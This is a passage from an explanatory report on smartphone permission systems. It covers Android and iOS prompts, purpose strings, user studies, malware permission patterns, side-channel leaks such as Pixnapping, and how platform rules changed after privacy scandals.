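Google has since made some approvals narrower or shorter, which reduces the harm when a saved decision no longer suits the user. Android 10 let users allow an app to access their location only while they were using it. About 11% of participants in the study by Cao and colleagues had that version, and two thirds of the location permissions they granted had this limit. Participants also said they would have preferred to make 24% of their grants temporary, more often when they felt uncomfortable about the grant.

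Android 11 introduced one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. The app keeps its access while the user has it open and for a short time afterwards, then has to ask again. This suits someone who wants to scan a single document or find one address. With an app they use every day, they have to answer the same prompt repeatedly, which can teach people to approve without reading. Cao and colleagues finished collecting data before Android 11 came out, so their results show that people wanted temporary grants, but not how people used them once they were available.

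The same release began to reset permissions automatically. If the user doesn't open an app for a few months, Android withdraws the dangerous permissions they granted it, and the app must request them again if they return to it. This initially covered apps that target Android 11 or later. Google then extended the feature to phones running versions as old as Android 6. Automatic reset requires no action from users, who may have forgotten the app is installed. But it doesn't stop an app they open every week from using an old approval for a new purpose.

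### Decisions made before the prompt

Users may have mostly decided by the time a prompt appears. For *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 Android users in the United States about how they find, choose and install apps and then answer permission requests. Many said they checked whether a request made sense for the app. One deleted the app for a camera that looks inside the ear because it requested access to her contacts. Another manually gave a digital picture frame's app access to his photos for ten minutes at a time, then withdrew it.

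Others had already decided. Some assumed that a friend or relative who recommended an app had checked it. People who needed an app for their bank, their job or their child's sports team felt they had no real choice and approved what it requested. Seven participants, including one who had already been affected by a data breach, were willing to grant permissions in return for coupons, points or gift cards. Almost everyone skipped the section of the Play store where developers declare what data an app collects, and relied on ratings and reviews instead.

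Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and people sometimes misremember why they tapped a button. But the interviews help explain why people approve so many requests they didn't expect. A clearer prompt might help the woman with the ear camera, who was judging the request on its merits. It would be much less help to a parent who has to install the team's app to find out when practice starts.

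## What do iOS purpose strings add to a prompt?

When an iPhone app asks for access to something private, the prompt includes a purpose string, a sentence in which the developer explains the request. On Android, the app has to give any explanation outside the prompt. Since iOS 6 in 2012, iOS has asked users for access to data such as contacts while they use an app. The change came the same year a programmer discovered that the social network Path was copying users' address books.

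Suppose that Ridgeline, the invented hiking app, has an iPhone version that can scan the codes on trail signs. Its developer adds two lines to the app's information property list, a settings file that does some of the work of Android's manifest:

```
<key>NSCameraUsageDescription</key>
<string>Ridgeline uses the camera to scan the codes on trail signs.</string>
```

Apple's *NSCameraUsageDescription* page defines the key of that name as a message that tells people why the app wants the camera. Other protected resources, such as location and photos, have their own keys. When the hiker first taps the scan button, iOS displays a prompt with the app's name and the resource it wants, then the developer's message, then the buttons to allow or refuse. The system asks "on behalf of your app", according to Apple's *Protected resources*, and the developer can write only the message.

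### What Apple requires

Purpose strings were optional in their first years. By iOS 10, released in 2016, an app without the required string stopped working. *Using device camera on iOS 10 causes the application to be terminated*, a bug report from the game engine maker Unity, describes an app that crashed instantly because its property list lacked the camera key.

Apple also checks for the string when a developer uploads an app. 달님개발자 (2022), in *[XCode] Missing Purpose String in Info.plist* reproduces the error message for a missing string. If the app includes a third-party library that refers to the camera, the developer has to supply a reason even if the app itself never uses the camera.

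These automatic checks can detect a missing string but not a bad one, so Apple's reviewers also read the wording under guideline 5.1.1, which covers data collection and storage. Adalo's *App Rejected*, a help page for people who build apps with its software, quotes the rejection notice: purpose strings must "clearly and completely describe the app's use of data" and usually give an example. In a talk for developers, Apple's review team explains that people need to know why the app needs access and what it will do with it. "Ridgeline needs your camera" would explain neither. Apple's design guidelines, in a copy kept by Glama, call for one brief, specific sentence.

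Apple's *Protecting the User's Privacy* also advises developers to request access when the app needs the data, and to give people who refuse another way to continue.

### How Android apps explain themselves

Android's permission prompt has no space for the developer's reason for the request, so an app has to show it separately, usually before the prompt or after a refusal. The developer both designs this explanation and writes its text. iPhone apps can add a similar screen, but they still need the purpose string.

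Many Android developers don't explain their permission requests. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) ran popular Play store apps automatically and found 2,569 permission requests. Only 16% came with an explanation, and about half of those explanations told the user only that the app needed the permission. The automated tool was better at finding requests that appear when an app opens than those deep inside it, so the true share of requests with explanations could differ.

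*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) examined 428 screens on which Android apps explained their permission requests. Most were small dialog boxes, and 69% named a specific feature that needed the permission. On 19% of the screens, the developer had made the button for continuing more prominent than the one for declining. Developers can't do that inside an iOS prompt, because Apple controls the buttons.

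### Do reasons change decisions?

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tested purpose strings soon after Apple introduced them, in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*. They showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of resource, including location, some with a reason and some without. People approved requests that gave a reason more often. The content of the reason made no difference, according to the summary of the study in *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026).

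In a 2021 study, Elbitar and colleagues separated the effect of giving a reason from the effect of timing. They built working mock-ups of 30 Android apps, each in four versions. The versions differed in whether the app requested the permission when it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, and in whether it gave a reason first. Each of the 473 participants tried four apps, one in each version, and said whether they would grant the request.

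In the study's statistical model, people granted 74% of requests made without a reason when the app opened, and 92% of those made with a reason at the point of use. The reason accounted for more of this difference than the timing did. Reasons also made people feel better informed, especially when the app asked as it opened and they had little other information. Asking at the point of use made people feel better informed only when the app gave no reason.

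Feeling informed is a weak measure, as the later experiment by Elbitar and colleagues shows. Its 960 participants, from 31 countries, each read four explanations that the researchers had assembled from standard parts. Replacing a vague reason ("for the app to work correctly") with a specific one ("to scan your documents") made people feel better informed but didn't measurably change how often they granted the permission. Adding an unsupported promise that the app would not collect or transfer personal data raised the odds of approval by 43%. Even referring people to a privacy policy on the app's website, without a link, made them feel better informed.

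The largest of these experiments found no effect at all. Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, showed 2,579 Android users in the United States location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. Each request gave either no reason or one of three kinds. The wallpaper app is the most revealing case, because it has no obvious need for anyone's location:

| Reason the wallpaper app gave | Share who refused |
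|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| To improve the service and the user's experience | 43.8% |
| "Your location is needed for app functionality" | 43.9% |
| To improve the service and optimise advertising | 42.1% |

The type of app did matter. Only 2.4% of participants refused the ride-sharing app. Afterwards, just 32% could pick out the reason they had seen last, so most had either not read it or forgotten it. But inattention can't fully explain the lack of an effect, since Berke and Johnson found none among the people who answered correctly either.

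One possible reason for the conflict with the earlier results is that people already know why a ride-sharing app wants their location. The 2021 experiment included many less obvious requests, and each participant saw some apps that gave reasons and some that didn't, which could have made a missing reason stand out. All of these experiments asked people to imagine a choice. The ten-country study described earlier looked at choices on people's own phones and found fewer refusals when the app gave an explanation, but developers who explain their requests may also make apps that people trust more.

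On this evidence, giving a reason sometimes makes people more willing to grant a request. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell justified requests from unjustified ones, which a purpose string would have to do to protect anybody.

### What people are unsure about

Users have questions about permissions that a good reason could answer. In *An (Un)Necessary Evil* (Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues, 2022), 400 adults, representative of the UK population, looked at the permissions requested by popular apps they used at least once a month. For each permission, they said whether they understood why the app needed it and, if so, whether it was relevant to how they used the app. The average participant was uncertain about one or the other for 56% of the requests.

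Uncertainty varied widely by app and permission. In the survey, 97% of people were sure about Google Maps wanting their location, but only 13% were sure about it wanting their contacts, and 6% about TikTok wanting their calendar. The survey measured whether people thought they understood, so some of the confident answers may have been wrong. It also listed the permissions without the developers' reasons. Purpose strings might have removed some of the doubt, but they might not have given people an accurate understanding.

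Shen and colleagues found that about 37% of the people they asked wrongly thought camera access also let an app read the pictures already on the phone. A purpose string is unlikely to correct this mistake, because it describes what the developer plans to do and not everything the permission allows.

Wording from the system can help people understand what they are allowing. In one study, 83% of iPhone users understood that "always allow" included times when the app was in the background, when the location prompt also had a button for allowing access only while the app was in use. In a 2013 study, before that button existed, only 17% of people knew that apps in the background could have the same access as apps on the screen. The two studies asked different people, so the button may not explain the whole difference.

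Shen and colleagues also tested adding facts to the prompt that the system would supply instead of the developer. They showed 1,200 people three imaginary requests, recorded their answers, then showed the same requests again with one extra fact. In one, a restaurant app asked for the user's contacts. Of the Android users who had first allowed this, 46% changed their minds when told that the app would read their contacts while they weren't using it. Of those who had first refused, only 8% changed their minds when told that it wouldn't. Bad news generally had more influence than good news, and people rated information about background access as the most helpful of the six kinds tested.

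Asking people the same question twice, with a warning in between, encourages them to change their answer, so a real prompt would probably have less effect. The changes weren't always well founded, either. A poor app store rating put off 62% of the same group, more than the warning about background access did, though a rating is weak evidence of what an app does with contacts. However, a phone can record whether an app reads the contact list in the background, so that information doesn't have to come from the developer.

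### The developer writes the reason

The developer who wants the access writes the purpose string, and many users don't realise this. Shen and colleagues found that 54.7% of iPhone users did not know it, and most of these people thought the explanations came from the system. Some interviewees pointed out that the explanations look the same in every app, and others doubted that a developer would have any incentive to help them decide. In the 2021 experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, where the explanations appeared in a separate box before the Android prompt, 37% still thought the operating system wrote them. Both groups suggest that the prompt should show who wrote the explanation, for example by putting the app's name in front of it.

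A label would correct the mistake about authorship, but it wouldn't hold the app to its stated reason. If the hiker lets Ridgeline use the camera to scan trail signs, iOS records only that Ridgeline may use the camera. It can't block a picture that Ridgeline takes for some other purpose. The same is true of an explanation on Android.

A true reason can also mislead by leaving things out. Shen and colleagues cite earlier Android research in which a significant proportion of explanations mentioned only an app's basic permissions while the app requested more. They also report that the purpose strings Tan and colleagues examined mostly described benefits to the user and left out the risks. Apple's reviewers can reject a purpose string for being vague, but a clear and specific one may still omit that the app sends the user's pictures to an advertising company.

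*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) surveyed 323 Android developers about a possible rule that apps must give a reason when they request location. Most supported the rule, and many expected it to lead more users to grant access. In their comments, developers repeatedly worried that apps would give dishonest reasons and asked how the platform would verify them.

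### Reasons from an approved list

For some iOS functions, developers must choose from reasons Apple has approved instead of writing their own. These functions are available to every app without a permission or a prompt, but they reveal small technical details about the phone, such as how much storage is free. A company can combine enough of these details to recognise the same phone in different apps, a practice called fingerprinting. In July 2023 Apple published a list of these functions, which it calls "required reason" interfaces. A developer who uses one must record the chosen reason in the app's privacy manifest, a file that accompanies the code.

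The list includes some ordinary functions. MacRumors' *Apple Developers Required to Justify Use of Some APIs* (2023) gives the example of `UserDefaults`, which apps use to store preferences. Ridgeline might use it to save the hiker's choice of miles or kilometres, and its developer would declare that the app reads and writes only its own settings.

In late 2023, Apple began warning developers whose apps used a listed interface without declaring a reason. Since 1 May 2024, according to the privacy company Kaamel, Apple's upload system has refused such apps. Suppliers of code libraries must declare their own reasons, so developers don't have to guess why a library needs a function, as they may have to with purpose strings.

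A fixed list prevents vague answers and gives Apple a specific statement to hold a developer to if there is evidence of misuse. But the upload check only confirms that the declaration exists. Whether the app keeps to it depends on how the information is used afterwards, possibly on a company's servers, where neither the phone nor a reviewer can easily track it. Users can't judge the declaration either, because iOS never shows it in a prompt.

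*Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness* reports 89% support among Android developers for a similar rule, although they preferred it to be optional. Their main concerns were compliance and enforcement. Developers who used fingerprinting were six times more likely than the others to support the rule, even though it would affect them most.

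## Did the protection levels match the harm apps did?

Android's protection levels matched the most obvious harms fairly well. Permissions that could cost people money or erase their data needed approval, and trivial ones such as vibration did not. The levels worked less well for privacy. Google let apps have some data without asking users, including data that revealed where they were or which phone they were using, and some apps obtained data that users had refused them.

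### What people feared

The major early smartphone platforms each warned users about a different set of actions. Egelman and Wagner (2012) knew of no user research behind these choices. In *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, they asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be by 99 risks arising from 54 things an app could do, then ranked the risks by the answers.

Users and Google agreed about the extremes:

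| What an app might do | Place in the ranking | Android's level for the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disable the phone | Top | signature |
| Call numbers that charge extra | Near the top | dangerous |
| Send texts that charge extra | Near the top | dangerous |
| Delete all the contacts | Near the top | dangerous |
| Vibrate without asking | Bottom | normal |

The researchers also asked 41 smartphone users to discuss the risks in their own words. The users found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but they might have taken legal action or demanded money over some of the highest-ranked ones.

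Any sensible scheme would rate breaking a phone as more harmful than making it vibrate, so this agreement is only a weak test of the levels. The cases in between are harder because the harm depends on what the app does with its access. An app that can read text messages might fill in a login code for the user or publish their private conversations. The survey could treat such outcomes as separate risks, and it covered nearly two for every capability. Android has to give the permission a single level, however the app uses it.

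How upset people would be also measures only the severity of a risk. People would be very upset if an app disabled their phone, but few apps have ever tried to do so. Egelman and Wagner therefore asked the same people about their experiences with misbehaving apps, and suggested that platforms use both severity and frequency to choose their warnings. A platform that used severity alone would warn people about many things that almost never happen.

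A protection level can't help where there is no permission to attach it to. When Felt and colleagues wrote their 2012 quiz, no permission covered photos.

### What malicious apps requested

If the dangerous level identifies the permissions that enable harm, malicious apps should request those permissions more often than ordinary apps do. Early Android malware fitted this expectation for text messages. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (Egelman, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reports that 73% of malware used text messaging, compared with 3% of legitimate apps. Criminals could make money directly from an infected phone by having it send messages to premium numbers.

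The 73% comes from a 2011 survey of phone malware that had permission data for only 11 malicious Android apps, so it represents eight apps. *Dissecting Android Malware* (Zhou and Jiang, 2012) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 1,260 malicious apps, which it compared with the same number of popular free ones. About 63% of the malicious apps requested permission to read text messages, compared with fewer than 3% of the popular apps.

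Other permissions separated the two groups less well, or separated them but weren't labelled dangerous. Internet access was among the most common requests in both groups. Malicious apps were about five times as likely to request permission to start whenever the phone was switched on, which is labelled normal. Starting automatically does no harm by itself, but it suits an app designed to keep running without the user having to open it.

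Even a large difference between the groups can mislead someone judging a single app, because malicious apps are rare. Suppose one app in 1,000 is malicious. Of 100,000 apps, 100 would be malicious, and at the rates Egelman and colleagues give, 73 of those would use text messages. So would about 3,000 of the other 99,900 apps. Only about 2.4% of the apps that use text messages would therefore be malware.

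Multiplying odds gives the same result. The permission is about 24 times as common in malware (73 divided by 3), so seeing it raises the odds that an app is malicious from 1:999 to about 24:999. That is strong evidence, but the odds are still low. The rule would also miss the 27% of malicious apps that don't use text messages.

Egelman and colleagues question whether people can follow the obvious advice to avoid apps that require text messaging. Somebody who wants a new messaging app can't avoid them. Malware can also hide among apps with good reasons for their requests. In Zhou and Jiang's collection, 86% of the samples were copies of legitimate apps with malicious code added, so their manifests included whatever permissions the original app needed.

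Malware authors also change their methods. Later banking malware has relied heavily on accessibility services, which users have to turn on in the settings. A list of suspicious permissions from 2012 would therefore be out of date, although the permission to send texts can still cost users money.

A permission is better evidence of what an app can do than of what its developer intends. A missing permission should be especially informative, because an app without access to text messages should be unable to send any, however malicious it is. This is true only if the system's checks cover every route to the protected data.

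### How apps got data without permission

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues tested whether the protection levels matched the harm apps did. They downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 of the most popular apps in the US Play store and ran each version for ten minutes on a real phone while a program tapped and swiped at random. The phones ran a modified version of Android 6 that recorded what the apps did, and the researchers decrypted the apps' network traffic where they could.

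The researchers searched the traffic for protected data, such as the phone's location, rather than starting from a list of known tricks. When an app had sent data it had no permission to read, they took its code apart to find out how it had obtained the data. They then searched all the apps for a distinctive piece of text from that code, to find others that could do the same.

The researchers found two ways around the security check. In a side channel, an app gets the same information, or something nearly as good, from a source the check doesn't cover. Their everyday example is that a rise in pizza deliveries to government buildings can reveal a political crisis. In a covert channel, two apps cooperate, and the one with permission passes the data to the one without it.

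| Data | Apps seen sending it without permission | Apps containing the code | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's IMEI, a permanent serial number | 13 | 159 | A file that another app had left in shared storage |
| The phone's network hardware address | 42 | 12,408 | A system function with no permission check |
| The address of the Wi-Fi router | 5 | 355 | A system file, or the router itself |
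| Precise location | 1 | 1 | Information stored inside photos |

One column counts apps that the researchers observed bypassing the permission system, and the other counts apps that contained code for doing so. The researchers observed only about 60, fewer than one in 1,000 of the apps tested. Many more contained the code, but most of these may never have needed to bypass the system. For example, of the 12,408 apps with code for reading the network hardware address, only 748 lacked permission to read it.

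The number of apps observed taking data without permission is also a minimum, because random tapping rarely gets past a login screen and some apps refuse connections that a researcher can decrypt. Reardon and colleagues did not look for leaks of contacts or text messages. They checked for email addresses, phone numbers and SIM card numbers, and found no app that had obtained these without permission.

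Most of the leaks came from libraries, which are ready-made code that developers add to their apps. A library has the same permissions as the app around it, and one company's library may be in hundreds of apps. The IMEI leaks came from libraries by the Chinese companies Baidu and Salmonads. When an app containing one of these libraries had permission to read the IMEI, the library saved the number in a hidden file on the phone. The same library in another app could then read the file, even if the user had refused to give that app permission. When the researchers replaced the stored number with an invented one, the libraries sent the invented number to the companies' servers.

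Twenty apps contained Baidu's code but lacked the permission, so they could get the IMEI only from the hidden file. Together they had at least 700 million installations. Disney's guide to its Hong Kong park, which used Baidu's maps, was one of the apps the researchers saw sending the IMEI to Baidu. Nothing suggests that Disney knew, and a developer who adds a map to an app doesn't normally inspect the map company's code. Any other app written to find and decode the file could also get the IMEI from it.

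The researchers acknowledge that Shutterfly, a photo service, may not have planned to track anybody when it sent the precise locations recorded in users' pictures to its servers. An innocent explanation is much harder to find for a library from the advertising company OpenX, because it first requested the router's address through Android's official function, which checks permissions, and used the unguarded system file only if Android denied the request.

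OpenX sent the address as a hash, a scrambled form that is supposed to be impossible to reverse. Hashing offers little protection for a router's address, which has only 48 binary digits. A computer with ordinary graphics hardware can hash all of the roughly 281 trillion possible addresses in minutes. A company that already has a map of router addresses could also hash every address on the map and look for a match.

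### Google's response

Reardon and colleagues reported the problem with the system file to Google in September 2018 and received a bounty. Google fixed many of the problems in Android 10, released in 2019. It allowed only privileged apps to read the IMEI and restricted access to the system file that had revealed the router's address. Phones began to use random network hardware addresses by default on Wi-Fi networks, and apps needed a separate permission to read the location stored in a photo.

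The fixes reached only people whose phones could run Android 10. When Reardon and colleagues began collecting data, most users had Android 6 or older. The researchers argued that Google should treat privacy flaws like security flaws and send fixes to every Android version it still supports. Otherwise, they wrote, people would have to buy a newer phone to get privacy.

The leaks had different causes and needed different repairs. If Google has put a permission at too low a level, it can move the permission to a stricter one. If harmless-looking data reveals something sensitive, the system can supply less of it or make it less precise. If the system fails to enforce its rules, someone has to fix the enforcement, because a stricter level doesn't stop an app that bypasses the check.

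### Permissions placed too low

The permission to view Wi-Fi information was the clearest case of a wrong protection level. It was classified as normal, so apps got it without a prompt, and it originally let them learn the address of the router the phone was connected to. Most routers stay in one place, and companies keep databases that match router addresses to locations, so an app could find out where the user was without the location permission, which is classified as dangerous.

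In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement of about a million dollars with the advertising network InMobi, which had inferred people's locations from nearby Wi-Fi equipment. Google required apps to have a location permission to scan for networks from Android 7, and to learn the name and address of the connected router from Android 8. OpenX's workaround still worked on Android 9 because the new rule didn't cover the file it read.

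Router addresses also show why it is hard to protect people with a label that describes the data but not its use. Two phones that connect to the same home router probably belong to people who live together or know each other. An advertising company can use the router's address to link those people without working out where the house is.

The phone's own network hardware address had a similar problem. It could identify the phone for as long as the phone lasted. People can reset the advertising identifier that Android provides for tracking, but that achieves little if a company has stored the old and new identifiers alongside this unchanging address. The permission that covered the address in the study was also normal, so a developer who declared it would have received the address without any prompt. The 42 apps that bypassed the check avoided listing the permission in the manifest, which only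 deprived users of the chance to notice it there.

### Should internet access need approval?

Internet access is still a normal permission, so the user has no ordinary way to refuse it. Yet nearly every privacy harm described so far depended on it. An app that reads the contact list is much less of a threat if it can't send the list anywhere.

Ridgeline, the invented hiking app, needs Android's internet permission to download maps. The same permission would let it send the hiker's route to an advertising company, because the permission covers connections to any server for any purpose. Some companies have even used connections that stay within the phone to link people's web browsing to the companies' own apps.

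The strongest reason to keep internet access at its current protection level comes from the malware studies. Almost every app requests it, malicious or not, so users would learn very little about an app from a prompt. They would also have to answer the prompt dozens of times while setting up a phone. Even without the permission, an app can sometimes send information out, for example by having the browser open a web address that contains the information.

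However, users can be allowed to refuse a permission without being prompted for it. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy, leaves network access on by default but lets the user turn it off for individual apps. Someone who installs a torch or calculator app can cut off its access without everyone else having to answer extra prompts. Such a switch would help only people who went looking for it, and an app that earns money from online advertising might be designed not to work without network access. Still, by giving internet access the normal level, Google decided both that Android wouldn't prompt people about it and that they couldn't refuse it. The fact that nearly every app needs internet access justifies leaving out the prompt, but not preventing people from refusing.

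### Harmless data that reveals something else

Motion sensors are the best-known source of data that seems harmless but isn't. The accelerometer measures changes in a phone's speed, and the gyroscope measures the phone's rotation. Apps use these sensors to turn the display, count steps and control games, and Android ordinarily lets apps read both without a prompt. *WhiteLie* (2025) tested this with an app called GyroSec, which collected readings from both sensors without the user's knowledge. The permission system did not restrict it.

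Tapping a phone's screen tilts the phone slightly, in a direction that depends on where the person taps. *TouchLogger* (Cai and Chen, 2011) used these movements to identify more than 70% of the keys that people pressed on a number pad. Sound also makes a phone vibrate, and *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, 2014) used a gyroscope to recognise up to 65% of the digits spoken by a person whose voice the system had been trained on.

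Recognising one of a few digits is far easier than following a conversation, and the experiments took place under favourable conditions. But thieves often want numbers, such as PINs and card details. Neither team needed access to the microphone or to what the user typed, so refusing an app every permission would not have protected the user.

Other data has similar uses. Reardon and colleagues cite research that tracked phones through small manufacturing differences in their sensors, which an app or website could read without permission. Another team estimated people's locations from changes in their phones' power consumption. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) describes eavesdropping on sound through the technical data that accompanies images from an Android camera.

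Putting motion sensors at the dangerous level would be an imperfect solution. A prompt asking whether a game may use the gyroscope would be accurate, but few people would guess that the gyroscope had anything to do with speech. Studies of permission prompts found that many people misunderstand even camera access. To judge a gyroscope prompt, they would need to know what a researcher could calculate from the readings, and new methods can be discovered after they have answered.

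Google instead limited how often apps can read the motion sensors. Apps that target Android 12 or later normally get at most 200 readings per second, and an app that wants more has to declare a permission called `HIGH_SAMPLING_RATE_SENSORS`. If the user has switched off the microphone for the whole phone, the limit applies even to apps with this permission.

Limiting a sensor to 200 readings per second helps because higher-pitched sounds take faster readings to capture. A sensor has to measure a vibration at least twice per cycle to record it faithfully, so at this rate it can directly capture vibrations of up to 100 cycles per second. The basic pitch of most adult voices is roughly 85 to 255 cycles per second, and the sounds that distinguish one word from another are mostly higher still.

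This is only a partial barrier. Higher-frequency vibrations appear in slow readings as false low-frequency ones, and a computer can learn to recognise the distorted pattern. The 2014 gyroscope experiment used about 200 readings per second, so the later limit would not have stopped it. The new permission is also at the normal level, so any developer can declare it and get the faster readings without a prompt. The declaration does, however, let an app store or a researcher see which apps request them.

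*WhiteLie* proposes a different defence, in which the system gives chosen apps false readings, much as Wijesekera and colleagues supplied whale song in place of microphone recordings. This suits a torch app better than Ridgeline, which would need true readings to show the hiker which way they were facing. Someone therefore still has to decide which apps get true readings.

Photos caused a simpler version of the problem. People who gave an app access to their pictures were thinking of the images, but the files could also record where and when each was taken. An app with enough of them could work out where somebody lived and when they travelled. Android 10 added a separate permission for photo locations, which worked well because the system could remove the location and still deliver the picture. It can't remove speech from a gyroscope reading in the same way, because the movement an app needs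 and the vibration that reveals speech arrive as a single measurement.

### Pixnapping, a flaw that no level covered

In 2025 researchers showed that an Android app with no permissions could read what other apps displayed, using an attack they called Pixnapping. In ITPro's *This new Android attack could let hackers swipe 2FA codes* (2025), Riccardo Paccagnella of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the researchers, called it "a fundamental violation of Android's security model" and compared it to letting every app secretly photograph the rest of the screen.

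The attack used a visual effect that lets Android apps blur whatever is behind their own windows. The time the blur took depended slightly on what was there, so by measuring it repeatedly, the malicious app could reconstruct parts of another app's display. It could recover only what the other app showed on the screen, but that includes private messages and login codes.

The researchers tested the attack on Google Authenticator, an app that displays six-digit login codes and replaces them every 30 seconds. They tried to steal 100 codes on each of four Google phones. *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* quotes their results:

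| Phone | Complete codes recovered | Average time per code |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 seconds |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 seconds |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 seconds |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 seconds |

On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the measurements were too noisy for the researchers to recover a code before it expired. On phones where the attack worked, a thief would often have had a few seconds left to use the code, but would also have needed the victim's password.

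No existing permission was at the wrong level, because the app used only display functions that every app can use. Google could have created a permission for blurring, but nobody would have had a reason to refuse it before the researchers discovered the leak. After the discovery, fixing the blur was a more direct solution than asking every Android user whether to allow it.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google's first fix makes a display process at most ten blur requests and ignore the rest. In the accompanying note, *Don't blur too many layers*, Mouri (2025), a Google engineer, calls the number arbitrary and says that an app requesting large numbers of blurs "probably isn't very valid anyways". The fix did not change any protection levels.

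Google released this patch in September 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48561* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists Android 13 to 16 as affected. The researchers then found a way around the patch by changing the timing of the attack. In October, Google told The Hacker News (*Pixnapping Android Flaw*, 2025) that the September patch was partial and that another would follow in December. Google also said it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

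The promised second patch for Pixnapping is hard to trace. The March 2026 version of Android's December 2025 security bulletin (Android, 2025) has no entry under Pixnapping's identifier. By then, Google had withdrawn several other fixes from the bulletin because they were incomplete. Google may have delivered the patch under a different identifier, so the missing entry doesn't prove that phones are still vulnerable. But users can't confirm that their phones are safe from Pixnapping by checking that they have every fix in the bulletin.

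## What made Google and Apple move permissions to stricter or looser levels?

Google and Apple sometimes changed permission rules within months of a scandal, and sometimes years after researchers had described the problem. Google fixed Pixnapping, however, without changing any permissions.

### Path and the address book

Until 2012, any iPhone app could read the user's whole address book without asking. Apple's guidelines required developers to get permission before sending such data anywhere, but iOS did not enforce this. On 8 February 2012, the developer Arun Thampi wrote on his blog that Path, a social network, had uploaded his contacts to its servers.

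The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later charged that Path had collected names, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth even from people who hadn't chosen its option to find friends among their contacts. According to the complaint, the app did this when a user first opened version 2.0 and again each time they signed back in.

Path apologised and promised to delete the data. Engadget's *iPhone address book issue prompts response from Apple* (2012) reports that Twitter also acknowledged storing contacts. It reproduces a letter in which two members of Congress asked Apple why users could switch off location access for each app but not address book access. They cited a blogger's claim that 13 of 15 developers he had surveyed kept databases with millions of contact records. The same day, a week after Thampi's post, an Apple spokesman promised that a future release would require the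 user's explicit approval for apps to access contacts.

That release was iOS 6, which came out on 19 September 2012 (Apple, 2012). According to Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6*, the address book appears empty to an app until the user grants access. Apps needed similar permission for calendars, reminders and photos. By then, LinkedIn had also drawn criticism for sending people's calendar entries to its servers in plain text (MacRumors, *Apple Requires User Permission Before Apps Can Access Personal Data*, 2012).

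Apple's contacts prompt came just over seven months after Thampi's post. But apps had been able to read contacts without asking since the App Store opened in 2008, so most of the exposure came before the post. The FTC settled with Path in 2013, after Apple had changed the rule. Path paid $800,000 for collecting information from about 3,000 children without their parents' consent. It also had to accept a privacy programme and 20 years of outside assessments for collecting address books.

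### Call logs and text messages

Android already required the user's approval before an app could read call logs or text messages, but any app could request it. In March 2018, reports revealed that Facebook had been collecting both from Android phones (PiunikaWeb, 2019).

Google (2018) announced a stricter rule on 8 October that year. The Hacker News (2018) ties it to Project Strobe, Google's review of outside developers' access to Google accounts and Android phones. Google had begun the review earlier in 2018 and during it found a privacy bug in Google+, its social network. 9to5Google's *Google removing Play Store apps that violate SMS, Call Log permission rules* instead presents the project as a response to that bug.

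Under the new rule, Google generally allows these permissions in Play store apps only if the user has chosen the app as the default for messages, calls or assistance. The exceptions listed by XDA Developers include spam blocking, companion apps for watches and other devices, and payments by text message. Developers have to apply for an exception, and Google decides whether to grant it.

In January 2019, Google began removing apps whose developers hadn't applied, and it gave those who had applied until 9 March (Google, 2019). The March deadline came five months after the announcement and about a year after the Facebook reports. Google (2020) reported that the number of apps accessing this data had fallen by 98%.

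The rule also took access away from apps that people wanted, including call recorders and automation tools. Google later added exceptions for some of them. WeLiveSecurity (2020) notes that some legitimate services had used text messages for security purposes.

Both permissions have kept Android's "dangerous" protection level, and an app from outside the Play Store can still ask the user for them.

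### Device identifiers and background location

Google took much longer to restrict access to the IMEI, the phone's permanent serial number. Researchers had reported as early as 2010 that Android apps were sending it to outside servers. Until Android 10 in 2019, an app could read it with the phone-state permission, which many users had approved without knowing that it covered a serial number.

Android 10 restricted access to a phone's IMEI to apps with a privileged permission, so an ordinary app can't read it even if the user agrees. The restriction applies whichever Android release the app targets. An app that was built for an older release and holds the old permission gets an empty or placeholder value, which makes it less likely to crash. No single event clearly prompted the change. Reardon and colleagues reported leaks to Google a year before Android 10 came out, but by then evidence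 had been building for most of a decade.

The same release, Android 10, added a separate permission for background location. Previously a single approval covered both foreground and background access, so Ridgeline, the invented hiking app, could have kept tracking the hiker after the walk. If an app built for an older release asks for location, the system adds the new permission to the request, and the user can still allow access only while using the app. In Android 11, Google removed the option for constant access from the prompt, so the user has to select it on a settings page.

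iOS had offered a "while using" form of location access since 2014. A year later, Wijesekera and colleagues found that people objected to more requests when the app was out of sight. Google therefore had both a working example and evidence of demand at least four years before it acted.

### Notifications

Until Android 13 in 2022, an app could send notifications as soon as the user installed it, and anyone who disliked them had to find the setting to turn them off. Google then made sending notifications a dangerous permission. Since 2009, iPhone apps had needed the user's consent for notifications sent from a server.

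On Android 13, a newly installed app can't send notifications until the user agrees. If the app targets Android 13, its developer chooses when to ask. Otherwise the system usually asks when the user first opens the app. Google let most apps already on a phone keep sending notifications after the phone was upgraded to Android 13.

The harm here was mostly annoyance, and the remedy has a similar cost, because most new apps now come with one more prompt.

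### Bluetooth, where a strict rule gave apps more data

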